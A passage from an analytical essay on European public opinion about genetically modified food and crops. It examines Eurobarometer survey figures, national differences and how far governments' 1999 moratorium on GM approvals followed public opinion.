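| Medicines | 1999 | 87% | 13% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| Genetic testing | 1996 | 94% | 7% | 62% | 4% | 34% |
| Genetic testing | 1999 | 92% | 8% | 50% | 5% | 45% |

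Gaskell writes that by 1999 "a majority of Europeans, 53%" opposed GM food. That figure is a share of those who had decided, and opponents made up only 24% of everyone interviewed. Among all respondents, opposition had risen by 4 points since 1996 and support had fallen by 11. For GM crops, opposition rose by only 3 points and support fell by 16. Each round used a new sample, so the figures do not show how individuals changed their views. The main change was that fewer people gave consistently favourable answers, and most of that drop was matched by growth in the undecided group, which Gaskell left out.

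The undecided share grew for all four uses, most of all for medicines, which were hardly controversial. If the argument over GM food had only made people unsure about GM food, the undecided share should have grown mainly there. The whole subject may have become more confusing, or the questionnaire or interviewing may have changed. Either way, the growth in opposition between 1996 and 1999 looks much larger among people who had decided than in the population as a whole.

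Doubts about GM food also extended beyond the 24%, since many people leaned against it without rejecting it on every count. In answer to separate questions in 1999, 59% of those interviewed thought GM food risky, 43% thought it useful and 38% thought it acceptable (Agence France Presse, 2000).

Medical uses stayed popular by any of these measures. Support for medicines and genetic tests became less consistent after 1996, but opponents never exceeded 6% of everyone interviewed. Support for medicines did not depend on thinking them safe. In 1999, risk-tolerant supporters made up 47% of people with a decided opinion on medicines, more than the 40% who saw no risk. Opinion on GM food therefore did not reflect opinion on biotechnology as a whole.

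### What "European opinion" averages

Gaskell weighted the results to 1,000 people per country, so Luxembourg, with fewer than half a million inhabitants, counts as much as Germany, with 82 million. The simple average of opposition to GM food across the fifteen countries is 52.9%, which matches the 53% for the EU. Weighting the national figures by population lowers opposition to roughly 51%. The difference is small because there were small countries among both the most supportive and the most opposed, but it leaves only a very narrow majority opposed among people with an opinion.

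In 1999, national support for GM food among the decided ranged from 75% in the Netherlands to less than 20% in Greece. (Gaskell gives Greek support as 14%, but the three Greek figures add up to only 95%, so the correct number may be 19%.) A little under half of each national sample counted as decided, so each figure has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, and a change between two rounds is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 6 points.

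The most detailed country-by-country account for 2002 is a Commission press release of 14 March 2003, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology contribute to biotech* (2003). For most countries, it gives the direction of change but not percentages. The table lists these directions alongside Gaskell's figures for 1999.

| Country | Support for GM food among the decided, 1999 | GM crops, 1996 to 1999 | GM crops, 1999 to 2002 | Average view of GM crops, 2002 | Net support for GM food, 2002 |
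|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 70% | No clear fall | Up | Favourable | Yes |
| Finland | 69% | Down | Up | Favourable | Yes |
| Ireland | 56% | Down | Up | Favourable | Yes |
| Portugal | 56% | Down | Up | Favourable | Yes |
| Netherlands | 75% | Down | Up | Favourable | No |
| Germany | 49% | Down | Stable | Favourable | No |
| United Kingdom | 47% | Down | Up | Favourable | No |
| Italy | 50% | Down | Down 10% | Opposed | No |
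| France | 35% | Down | Stable | Opposed | No |
| Denmark | 35% | Down | Up | Opposed | No |
| Austria | 29% | No clear fall | Up | Opposed | No |
| Greece | 14% or 19% | Down | Up | Opposed | No |

Support for GM crops fell between 1996 and 1999 in every country except Spain and Austria. Spain was one of the most favourable countries throughout. Austria was the least favourable in 1996, so it had less support to lose. The release's description of these changes contains the garbled phrase "both GM crops". Carstens (2003), in *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin*, an article in the newspaper *European Voice*, takes this to mean both crops and food. In the table, the trend covers only crops, which is the safer reading.

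By 2002 support had recovered somewhat in most countries, though not in Italy, France or Germany. In *Climate change for biotechnology?*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003) also found that people in Britain had become less opposed to GM food and crops since 1999. GM crops had net support in eight countries and met net opposition in six, Luxembourg and five of those in the table. These six included all five countries whose governments had led the call for a moratorium. Sweden appears on neither list, presumably because opinion there was close to neutral. GM food had net support only in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Finland.

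Gaskell notes that three of those four (Spain, Portugal and Finland) were also the most favourable to biotechnology in 1996 and 1999. He suggests that people in newly modernising economies saw it as a means of progress, while people in richer countries had grown more sceptical of progress. Yet he warns that it would probably be naive to explain the pattern by geography or culture. The Netherlands fits the economic explanation badly, because it was rich and had the highest support for GM food in 1999.

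Three-quarters of decided people in the Netherlands supported GM food in 1999, but three years later the country had no net support for it. Dutch opinion may have turned against GM food while becoming more favourable to GM crops. The measures may also differ, since the release describes some publics as opposed "on average", which suggests that the team averaged scores from −2 to +2. If 60% of people tend to agree that GM food should be encouraged and 40% definitely disagree, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and the country counts as opposed despite the majority in favour. CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* changed the release's "overall support" for GM food in four countries to "majority support", which has a different meaning.

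### The optimism index

The surveys also asked whether biotechnology would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, make it worse or have no effect. The question covered the whole field, including medicine, so an optimistic answer did not imply approval of GM food. According to the Commission's figures for the 2002 round, 44% expected an improvement, 17% expected things to get worse and 25% did not know, which leaves 14% who expected no effect.

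Gaskell's team combined the answers into an index that excludes people who answered "don't know". If *O* is the share of optimists, *P* the share of pessimists and *N* the share who expected no effect, the index is (*O* − *P*)/(*O* + *P* + *N*). It ranges from −1, if everyone with a view is a pessimist, to +1, if they are all optimists. The index for 2002 is (44 − 17)/(44 + 17 + 14) = 27/75, or 0.36.

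The 44% who were optimists are a share of everyone interviewed, since the same breakdown includes the 25% who did not know. Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech*, an item on a New Zealand news site, wrongly gave the figure as a share of those who expressed an opinion. Among people with a view, 59% (44/75) were optimists. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotechnology, European perceptions* (2003) made a similar mistake in reporting that "the majority are optimistic" while giving the share of optimists as 43%.

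Its full breakdown was 43% optimistic, 17% pessimistic, 12% expecting no difference and 27% undecided, which differs slightly from the Commission's. The most likely reason is a correction, since the team's report went into a second edition a week after the press release, and Outsourcing-Pharma's article appeared ten days after that. The index is again 0.36 (26/72).

The Commission's release was also unclear about whether optimism had risen. It described the 44% as "about the same percentage as in 1999", but then said that optimism had increased since 1999 after a decade of decline. The earlier answers show that it had increased. Agence France Presse reported 47% optimists and 19% pessimists for 1996, and 41% and 23% for 1999, so the lead of optimists over pessimists was 28 points in 1996, 18 in 1999 and 27 in 2002. The share of optimists rose by only 3 points after 1999, but with samples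 of 16,000 chance would not readily produce even that rise, and the share of pessimists fell by 6 points. If as many people had no opinion in the earlier rounds as in 2002, the index fell from 0.37 to 0.24 and then rose to 0.36.

Optimism about biotechnology did not always move with opinion on GM crops. In Germany and the Netherlands, it rose between 1996 and 1999 while support for GM crops fell. Everywhere else, optimism rose after 1999. The optimism index is therefore a poor substitute for the questions on food and crops, although it is easier to compare over time.

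### Benefit, morality and risk

Officials and companies tended to assume that people opposed GM food because they overestimated its dangers, and that better information about risk would reassure them. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) tested that assumption with the 1999 data in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*. They used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each belief is associated with wanting to encourage a use of biotechnology when the other beliefs are held constant. The standardised weights were between 0.5 and 0.7 for usefulness and moral acceptability, and typically between 0.2 and 0.35 for risk.

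A simpler version of the result comes from two other survey statements, that GM food would benefit many people and that it posed no risk to future generations. Gaskell and colleagues divided people into four groups by their answers and looked at how many in each group wanted to encourage GM food.

| View of GM food | Share of the group analysed | Wanted to encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and no risk | 14% | 81% |
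| Benefits and risk | 18% | 52% |
| No benefits and no risk | 6% | 27% |
| No benefits and risk | 62% | 17% |

Among people who saw a risk, those who also saw benefits were 35 points more likely to want GM food encouraged (52% against 17%). Among people who saw no risk, the gap was 54 points. The gap between people who saw a risk and those who did not was smaller, at 29 points among people who saw benefits and 10 points among those who saw none. Most people who thought GM food was safe but had no benefits did not want it encouraged, so reassurance about safety alone would have won over few people who saw no benefits.

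Gaskell and colleagues go further and suggest that many people never weighed risk against benefit, because once they had decided that GM food offered nothing, they had no reason to consider the risk. Their evidence is a statistical interaction in which risk was more closely tied to people's final judgement when they saw benefits than when they did not. The interaction is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Adding it to a model that already included background factors such as trust and education raised the share of variation explained only from 27.0% to 27.3%. They also concede that people might simply give different weights to the same two considerations.

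A harder problem is that each respondent answered all the questions in one interview. Someone who disliked GM food for any reason would tend to call it useless and immoral as well as undesirable, and "morally acceptable" and "should be encouraged" may have sounded like nearly the same question. Gaskell and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that feelings about a technology can shape beliefs about its risks, rather than the reverse. The surveys therefore show which beliefs went with support and give good grounds for doubting that fear of risk was the whole explanation, but they cannot establish that a more useful GM food would have been popular.

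Other evidence makes the emphasis on benefits more convincing. Nearly half of the decided respondents supported GM medicines despite seeing a risk in them. Gaskell and colleagues also point to mobile phones, which Europeans bought in growing numbers while newspapers discussed whether the phones damaged the brain. Americans were also asked whether GM food was useful, and 69% said it was, compared with 46% of Europeans in the seventeen countries analyzed.

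The 62% who saw risk and no benefits were also only about a third of those asked, because the analysis left out people who answered "don't know" or chose the neutral option. Half of the sample, roughly 8,500 people, judged these statements about GM food (the other half judged animal cloning), and the exclusions reduced that group to 4,524. Of those who remained, about 33% wanted to encourage GM food. Support in the autumn of 1999 was therefore 21%, 33% or 47%, depending on who is counted.

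Supporters also had reservations. Half of those who saw no risk in GM food agreed that it threatened the natural order, as did 65% of risk-tolerant supporters and 90% of opponents. Even among people who saw no risk, 57% thought it "fundamentally unnatural" whatever its benefits. These figures are probably inflated because some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out. The groups differed more on whether they dreaded the idea of GM food, with 84% of opponents and 31% of supporters saying they did. Focus group participants, who could raise their own concerns, also complained that GM food was unnatural and doubted whether anyone needed it.

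### Knowledge and salience

Philippe Busquin, the EU's research commissioner, blamed public scepticism partly on a lack of scientific information. The surveys included ten true-or-false statements about biology, such as the claim that GM tomatoes contain genes while ordinary ones do not. Only about a third of Europeans knew this was false, and that share hardly changed between 1996 and 2002, while support for GM food fell and partly recovered. Changes in this kind of knowledge are therefore unlikely to explain the swing in support.

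Within a single round, better-informed Europeans were somewhat more likely to believe that GM food had benefits, but no more convinced that it was safe. Each additional correct answer lowered the odds of seeing risk without benefits, as opposed to risk with benefits, by about 12%, so five more would roughly halve those odds (0.88⁵ = 0.53). Among people who saw benefits, knowledge made no measurable difference to whether they also saw a risk, but trust did. People who thought that government, industry and shops were doing a good job on biotechnology were more likely to see benefits and less likely to see risk.

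It is less clear how much people cared. In a different survey from May and June 2001, the European Commission's *Europeans, science and technology* (2001), about 95% agreed with the statement that they wanted the right to choose when it came to GM food, and 71% agreed that they did not want this type of food. The Scientist's *Consumer fear cancels European GM research* reports that 86% wanted it introduced only if it was proven safe, as did 79% in a later survey of 13 countries then outside the EU, including the ten that joined in 2004. These majorities are much larger than those in the biotechnology rounds because the statements were easier to agree with. Few people would turn down a right to choose or ask for food that had not been proven safe, and such answers do not show whether someone would give up anything to avoid GM food.

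In the 1999 round, more than half of respondents said they would pay more for food without GM ingredients. That is a stronger sign of concern, though respondents did not have to act on their answers. None of these questions required people to rank GM food against unemployment or crime. When the Eurobarometer began asking regularly about the most important issues facing each country, its list included health care and the environment but not GM food.

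A 2010 Eurobarometer on food risks comes closer to measuring salience, because it used both open and closed questions. Fewer than one in ten people mentioned GM organisms when asked an open question about the problems or risks they associated with food, but 66% said they were worried about GM organisms in food when interviewers named them. American polls on nuclear testing show the same gap between prompted and unprompted worry.

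### After 2002

The 2002 recovery did not last for GM food. The next two biotechnology rounds took place in late 2005, when 25 member states were covered, and in January and February 2010. Between those rounds, the share of people who agreed that GM food should be encouraged fell from 27% to 23%, while the share who disagreed rose from 57% to 61%, according to the European Commission's *Biotechnology* (2010). These shares include everyone interviewed, so they are not comparable with the 1999 figure of 47% support, which excludes undecided respondents. By 2010, the EU had been approving GM products again for six years.

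Optimism about biotechnology as a whole held up better, with 52% of respondents in 2005 and 53% in 2010 expecting it to improve life. The optimism index still fell because more people expected biotechnology to make things worse, according to Nanowerk's summary of the team's 2010 report, *Winds of change?* The index rose only in Finland, Greece and Cyprus, and pessimists outnumbered optimists only in Austria.

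In the 2010 round, interviewers also asked separately about adding genes from the same species and from a different one, which the old question on GM crops had not clearly separated. They described apples that resist disease because of an added gene, and 55% of respondents wanted to encourage them if the gene came from another apple variety, but only 33% if it came from another species. Both figures are well above the 23% for GM food in general, which suggests that many people who rejected GM food in general would have considered a particular product with a clear purpose.

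Later EU surveys have moved away from the four questions. In 2019 a Eurobarometer for the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, found that 60% of respondents had heard of GM ingredients in food or drink and 27% counted them among the food topics that concerned them most. Only 21% had heard of genome editing, which changes an organism's own genes at a chosen point, and 4% counted it among their main concerns. The drop from the 66% who were worried in 2010 to 27% is mostly due to a change in the question, because in 2019 people chose a few concerns from a list instead of rating each one. The 4% figure is weak evidence of whether people would accept genome editing, since about four out of five had not heard of it.

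## Comparing dates and countries: did European governments follow opinion on GM crops?

The EU stopped approving new GM products between the Eurobarometer surveys of late 1996 and late 1999, so those surveys alone cannot show whether support for GM food fell before or after the halt. The American Society of International Law dates the last approval to October 1998, while BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reports that the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998. The two dates are compatible, because the products authorised in October were carnations. Polls taken between the two surveys can help establish the order of events, and the most useful ones come from Britain.

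### A pollster's warning to Monsanto

In November 1998 Greenpeace obtained leaked research on British opinion. Stanley Greenberg, an American pollster who had advised Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, had done the research for Monsanto, the American company behind much of the GM seed then on sale. According to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, the share of people who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998, and the share who were extremely negative rose from 20% to a third. FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives the October 1997 figure as 35% instead of 38%. With samples of about 1,000, chance could explain a rise of only about 4 points, so opinion had moved whichever figure is right.

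The memos describe "an on-going collapse of public support", according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. Greenpeace had an interest in publicising them, but the research is hard to dismiss as propaganda because Monsanto paid for it, and a consultant gains little by telling a client that its product is failing.

Monsanto had spent £1 million that summer on newspaper advertisements meant to win over better-off Britons. Companies run such campaigns on the assumption that people will become less wary of GM food if they understand its science and benefits. Durant and Legge (2005) later examined this assumption by modelling individual answers to the 1999 Eurobarometer. Greenberg's focus groups had already given Monsanto reason to doubt it, because support for the company's products fell when moderators told participants that British food safety agencies had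 approved a seed.

Whether British opinion shifted before the halt depends on the date used for the halt. The whole rise in opposition came before the carnation approvals of October 1998 and the declarations of June 1999. If the halt began in April 1998, one survey came before it and the other after. Greenberg described the decline in support as steady and perhaps faster towards the end. At a steady pace, about half of the decline would have come by April.

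Opinion in Britain is also a poor substitute for opinion in the countries that led the halt. The longest series for those countries is the optimism index, which measures whether people expect biotechnology to improve life. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) gives the index for each country from 1991. By 1996, before approvals stopped, it had fallen in all five countries that would call for a suspension, for instance from 0.70 to 0.22 in Greece and from 0.65 to 0.54 in Italy. But it had also fallen in every other country surveyed in both years except Portugal. Doubt about biotechnology therefore grew before the halt, but it was too widespread to explain why those five governments acted and others did not. The link is weaker still because the question covered medicine as well as food.

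The order of events is clearer in Austria, where low public support preceded a government ban. In the autumn of 1996, only 31% of Austrians with a decided view supported GM food, the lowest figure in the EU. In February 1997, the government banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved. By the end of 1999, Luxembourg and France also had national restrictions on approved crops, and Reuters reported that the Commission was unlikely to take such countries to court soon, although the EU's scientific committee had found no new evidence to justify Austria's ban.

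### Newspapers and supermarkets

British newspapers have often been blamed for turning the public against GM food. For *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) collected coverage from eleven national newspapers and four BBC programmes between January and June 1999. They date the start of the surge in coverage to 11 and 12 February, when a group of scientists backed Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had said on television that GM potatoes damaged rats' immune systems. For eight to ten days GM food was the lead story in the national press and on television and radio. The *Daily Mail* and the *Independent on Sunday* had launched campaigns for a moratorium the weekend before the surge.

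Greenberg had found a majority against GM food five months earlier, so the February coverage cannot have started the decline, though it may well have deepened it. Durant and Lindsey argue that press coverage escalates when it matches worries people already have, and the dates fit that well. They also found that political correspondents wrote more of the news stories than anyone else, while science correspondents never wrote more than 15%. By then the parties were in dispute over GM food. William Hague, the Conservative leader, wanted a moratorium, and Blair repeatedly refused one.

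Iceland, a frozen food chain, announced in April 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-label products. That September, Greenberg's team interviewed managers at six larger chains, including Tesco, Asda and Marks & Spencer. The managers had not yet given up on GM food. One expected shoppers to accept it, while others put the chance of losing to the pressure groups at fifty-fifty. But they were ready to welcome a moratorium because they wanted someone else, preferably the government, to take over persuading the public. After the February coverage, most of the food industry quickly stopped using GM ingredients.

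Shoppers' views only partly explain the decision by Iceland, the small supermarket chain that moved first. Gaskell notes that its chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, and that the other chains followed less because of safety than to protect their competitive position. In focus groups, the withdrawals confirmed people's suspicions, and some participants concluded that they had been eating unsafe food for years without anyone telling them. The supermarkets were both reacting to public opinion and changing it, and dates alone cannot separate the two effects.

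In Britain, the public turned against GM crops first, followed by the press and then most of the shops. Britain has the best evidence that opinion moved early, but its government did not follow that opinion, at least in Brussels. Michael Meacher, the environment minister, told Parliament on 1 July 1999 that Britain had not supported the call for a suspension and doubted that it was legal (Hansard).

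### What governments signed in June 1999

The text of both declarations is in the Danish parliamentary papers, in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). It confirms which five governments promised to suspend approvals, and shows that seven signed the precautionary declaration. Some lists give only six signatories because they leave out Spain. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

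The five governments wrote of "the need to restore public and market confidence", and the seven began with "the increasing public concern" about health and the environment. Ministers evidently had public opinion in mind, which is part of what Graham requires before crediting the public with influence on American nuclear policy. But neither text mentions a poll, and a government may cite public concern to justify something it wants for other reasons.

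The table compares the declarations with support for GM food in the 1996 and 1999 surveys. The percentages come from Gaskell and colleagues and leave out people without a decided view. Their 1999 figure for Greece is 19%, which resolves the earlier confusion over that number.

| Declaration | Country | Support, 1996 | Support, 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend approvals | Italy | 61% | 49% | −12 |
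| Suspend approvals | Luxembourg | 56% | 30% | −26 |
| Suspend approvals | France | 54% | 35% | −19 |
| Suspend approvals | Greece | 49% | 19% | −30 |
| Suspend approvals | Denmark | 43% | 35% | −8 |
| Apply precaution | Spain | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Apply precaution | Netherlands | 78% | 75% | −3 |
| Apply precaution | Finland | 77% | 69% | −8 |
| Apply precaution | Belgium | 72% | 47% | −25 |
| Apply precaution | Germany | 56% | 49% | −7 |
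| Apply precaution | Sweden | 42% | 41% | −1 |
| Apply precaution | Austria | 31% | 30% | −1 |
| Neither | Ireland | 73% | 56% | −17 |
| Neither | Portugal | 72% | 55% | −17 |
| Neither | United Kingdom | 67% | 47% | −20 |

The 1996 figures are safer to use because the 1999 interviews took place about five months after the declarations, and governments may have influenced opinion by then. In 1996, support was lower in each of the five countries that would later demand a suspension than in any of the three that would sign no declaration. If opinion and policy were unrelated, the chance of such a complete split would be 1 in 56, so the figures are fairly good evidence of a link.

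The seven countries in between do not fit the pattern. They include the three most favourable publics in the EU, in Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, and the two least favourable in 1996, in Austria and Sweden. Because opinion varied so widely, the group's 1996 average of 62% is a poor guide to opinion in any one of them.

If only a signature on the suspension declaration counts as opposition to GM approvals, ten of the fifteen governments agreed with the majority of their publics in 1999. The exceptions were Austria, Belgium, Germany, Sweden and Britain. But the signatories of the milder declaration also intended to authorise nothing until someone had shown that it did no harm. If their signatures count as opposition too, eleven governments agreed with their publics, and the exceptions were Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Britain. Neither count is much higher than the seven or eight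 matches expected by chance. Opinion in Italy, Germany, Belgium and Britain was also so evenly split that sampling error could have put the majority on either side.

Austria is the easiest exception to explain. It already had a national ban, so its government could satisfy a hostile public without leading a fight in Brussels. Britain is harder to explain, because British and Italian opinion was practically the same in late 1999, yet Italy helped to block approvals while Britain argued against blocking them. Ireland's position is less clear than the table suggests. It signed neither declaration but joined France and Italy in staying out of the majority's agreement on a tighter directive, according to CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*.

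The level of public support matches the governments' declarations better than the change in support does. Between 1996 and 1999, average support fell by 19 points in the five countries that wanted a suspension, 18 points in those that signed neither declaration, and only 8 points in the precautionary group. Governments whose voters were turning against GM food were thus as likely to ignore the change as to act on it. Support in the five had started lower than elsewhere, and by the autumn of 1999 it had fallen below half in all of them.

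All of these comparisons use opinion on GM food, although the declarations dealt with permission to grow and sell GM organisms. Opinion on GM crops in 2002 matches the declarations more closely, since all five countries that declared a suspension were among the six opposed to the crops. By then, however, the moratorium was at least three years old, and the five governments had been giving their citizens reasons to distrust GM crops throughout that time.

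### Recovery without approvals, approvals without recovery

Support for GM food rose in eleven of the EU's fifteen member states between 1999 and 2002, but the EU authorised no new GM products until May 2004. If approvals had followed opinion, they should have resumed as support recovered. The averages below partly explain the delay.

| Declaration in 1999 | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
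| Suspend approvals (five countries) | 53% | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| Apply precaution (seven countries) | 62% | 54% | 60% | 43% |
| Neither (three countries) | 71% | 53% | 67% | 56% |

Almost all of the recovery in support took place outside the five countries that were blocking approvals. In those five, gains in Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg barely outweighed further losses in France and Italy. The governments that mattered most had therefore seen hardly any increase in support at home, although an EU-wide figure would suggest that governments had ignored a shift in opinion.

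The end of the moratorium is much harder to attribute to opinion. By late 2005 support was lower than in 2002 in all three groups. Some of that drop may come from a change in the questionnaire. In 2005 interviewers described GM food as coming from plants or micro-organisms with altered genes, while the older description had referred only to "modern biotechnology". They also asked only half the sample, which leaves about 250 decided people in each country and a margin of error of about 6 points. Even allowing generously for both problems, there is no sign in the surveys that growing support brought approvals back.

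Wlezien's thermostatic model could account for part of the sequence. People may have relaxed about GM food while the moratorium protected them from new products, then grown warier once approvals resumed. France and Italy do not fit this pattern, since support fell there while the moratorium was in force. Few Europeans probably noticed the restart, because the first new approval was for a tinned sweetcorn. Gaskell and colleagues attribute the fall in support after 2002 to a drop in the number of people who saw a risk in GM food but supported it anyway. They think the new EU rules did little to reassure the public.

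The five governments' condition explains the timing better, since the labelling and traceability rules they had demanded were in place by late 2003. The WTO complaint that year gave the Commission a second reason to restart approvals. The two came within a few months of each other, so their effects are difficult to separate.

National governments did not have to change their minds, either, because the Commission approved the sweetcorn itself in May 2004 after ministers failed to agree. It had long believed that it was obliged to process applications. In 1999 the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, wrote of "a clear legal obligation" to follow the directive's procedures in her reply to the French declaration, as BioWorld reported at the time. The Commission then went almost five years without using its power to break the deadlock.

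### How ministers voted after the moratorium

Votes on individual products give a better record of national positions than a pair of declarations. Ministers in the Council usually settle their differences before a vote, so the result doesn't show who disagreed. In *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, Mühlböck and Tosun (2018) studied Council votes on GM authorisations because the subject is too contentious for the usual consensus, and the votes therefore reveal national interests.

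A tally of later votes on GM crops, published in the trade magazine Seed World, shows that the camps became stable. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Britain and Spain were among the countries that voted for approval at least 80% of the time. Austria, Luxembourg and Greece voted against it at least 80% of the time. In 2005, support for GM food averaged 50% in the first five countries and 19% in the other three, so on the whole the votes matched opinion.

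Some countries were exceptions. Only 32% of decided Swedes supported GM food in 2005, but Sweden regularly voted for approvals. Lithuania regularly voted against them, although 54% of its decided public was in favour. France and Italy, which had demanded the suspension in 1999, often abstained in the committee that votes before the Council does. Approval needs a qualified majority, so abstaining has nearly the same effect as voting no, but it suits a divided government because the minister does not have to defend a position to either side.

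Governments seem to respond to voters on European matters more generally. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017), in *Government responsiveness in the European Union*, analysed voting on EU legislation and found that governments respond to domestic opinion even when they act in an international body, because they still face elections at home. Governments were more likely to oppose extending the EU's authority when their electorates were sceptical of European integration. This makes it more plausible that opinion influenced GM policy too, but the opinion studied was mostly about integration, which is a separate question from GM crops.

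### The American contrast

By the time Europe stopped approving GM crops, the United States had approved them and planted millions of acres. *Worlds Apart?*, a 1999 article in *Science* by Gaskell and colleagues, compared the two publics using the 1996 Eurobarometer and a 1997 American survey. Americans supported GM food more than Europeans did and had more trust in its regulators.

Americans were less content with GM food than their government's policy suggests. Pew Research Center's *Broad Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods* reported that in 2002, 55% of Americans and 89% of the French said that scientifically altering fruit and vegetables was bad. The answer on offer mentioned harm to health and the environment, which probably raised both percentages, and earlier surveys had found most Americans willing to call GM food useful. Still, a government that followed majority opinion could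 have found support for restriction in the United States as well as in France.

Gaskell and colleagues report that in 2005 Canadians held views on GM food rather similar to those of Europeans, while Americans saw it as much more beneficial and less risky. Yet Canada grew GM canola on a large scale and joined the United States in suing the EU. Because Canada and Europe had opposite policies despite similar public opinion, something other than opinion must account for much of the difference.

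In *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, Bernauer and Meins (2003) explain the difference between European and American regulation by how well consumers and producers could each act together, and how much access they had to the political system. In Europe, public outrage strengthened the campaign groups, which could lobby national governments as well as the EU institutions. Their campaigns also split the producers, since supermarkets with brands to protect had different interests from seed companies. In the United States, seed companies, food manufacturers and farmers stayed united, and campaigners had little access to the central regulatory system.

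In this account, opinion can play an important role without governments having to obey majorities. This is close to Olson's view that organised groups usually beat unorganised ones, except that here anger among the unorganised public helped one set of groups to organise. The account's weakness is that outrage, campaigning and the breakup of the producers all developed together, and comparing two cases cannot show how much each contributed.

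*Seeds, food and trade wars* gives public opinion even less weight. It finds some differences between American and European polls but calls any claim that the WTO dispute resulted directly from public opinion "tenuous", and suggests that interest groups may have encouraged the conflict. This is convincing for the lawsuit, which exporters wanted, but less so for the moratorium, because the groups that demanded one would have had far less political support to offer ministers if most French and Greek shoppers had been happy to eat GM food.

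Timing also helped the Americans. Gaskell observes that the United States had debated its rules at length and settled them before GM products reached the shops, while Europe was still arguing over its own when American shipments began to arrive. To halt GM crops, American officials would have had to intervene against crops already in the fields, whereas European officials only had to stop approving new ones.

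### Mad cow disease, farmers and thirty votes

Mad cow disease is the most popular rival explanation. After years of reassuring the public about beef, the British government admitted in March 1996 that infected beef had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in people. Durant and Lindsey found references to mad cow disease in a quarter of British articles on GM food in January 1999, and in 13% over the whole five months. They consider it an important cause of the dispute. Memories of the government's reassurances about beef could explain why approval by a food safety agency made Greenberg's focus groups more suspicious.

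The beef scandal came too early to explain the fall in support, though. In a Eurobarometer survey seven months after the announcement, 67% of decided respondents in Britain still supported GM food, and support fell by 20 points only after that. The scandal is better understood as having left people ready to distrust the next assurance about food. The first shipments of American soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans reached Europe in the autumn of 1996, and shoppers could not avoid them. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* makes a compatible argument about politics. It argues that a systemic crisis gave more authority to a coalition of GM opponents who demanded openness and public participation, while WTO rules strengthened the supporters' case that science could establish the risks. The law that replaced the moratorium combined the two positions.

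Protection for European farmers may have made the moratorium easier for farm ministers to tolerate, but farm interests don't explain the split among governments very well. European farmers had less to gain from GM crops than their larger American competitors, and the halt kept some foreign products out. Earlier approvals stayed in force, however, so shipments of approved American soya could continue. France and Spain both had large farm sectors, yet France demanded a suspension, while Spain, where support for GM food was 70%, signed only the milder text and went on to plant tens of thousands of hectares of GM crops.

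These accounts all understate the importance of the voting rules. In June 1999, ministers rejected French and Greek calls for a formal moratorium, but one took effect in practice. The five governments had 30 votes, four more than they needed to block a product, and ten of those votes were Italy's. Without Italy, the other four would have been six votes short and needed help from the precautionary group. In the autumn of 1999, Italians with a decided view were split 49% to 51%.

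## Focus groups, public debates and buying experiments on GM food

In the year before the 1999 Eurobarometer, researchers who listened to Italians discuss GM food met few people who were firmly for or against it. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports on 55 focus groups, which are small discussions led by a moderator. The European Commission funded the project, known as PABE, which held 11 groups each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. The team chose groups that it expected to disagree with one another.

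### Doubts about institutions

Most participants had mixed feelings. They saw possible benefits in GM crops but wanted to know who needed them, who would profit, who had decided to develop them and who would be held responsible if something went wrong. Few knew much about genetics. Participants relied mainly on their memories of how governments and companies had handled earlier technologies, and they expected people to break the rules for GM crops as they had broken others. Brian Wynne, one of the project's leaders, told Inf'OGM's *EUROPE* (2002) that the conflict came from how institutions handled such questions, not from the technology.

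The team also interviewed officials, companies and campaigners about what they thought the public believed. It listed ten "myths" and compared them with what it had heard in the focus groups.

| Common belief about the public | What the focus groups suggested |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of science is the main problem | People knew little about the technique, but few of their worries rested on mistakes about it |
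| People are either for or against GM organisms | Most were ambivalent |
| They accept GM medicine and refuse GM food | They preferred medical uses, partly because they thought medicines were better tested and regulated |
| They are selfish towards poor countries | They liked the aim of helping but doubted that companies would achieve it |
| They want labels so that they can choose | They also wanted to boycott companies and to trace any harm |
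| They wrongly think GM organisms are unnatural | They did call them unnatural, but did not think other modern farming was natural |
| Mad cow disease destroyed their trust | They saw it as a typical example of how institutions behave |
| They demand zero risk | They took uncertainty for granted and objected when officials denied it |
| Their objections are ethical or political, not about risk | Their worries about risk and ethics were hard to separate |
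| Sensational media manipulate them | They interpreted and judged what they read and heard |

"Myth" is too strong a word for some of these. People did prefer medical uses, as the Eurobarometer had also found, and the groups were not designed to test the influence of the media. The emphasis on institutions resembles the hypothesis in the team's original proposal, that people worry more about risks when they feel unable to influence decisions, and researchers may notice a theme more readily when they expect it. But the groups resembled one another more closely than the team expected, which is harder to attribute to its assumptions.

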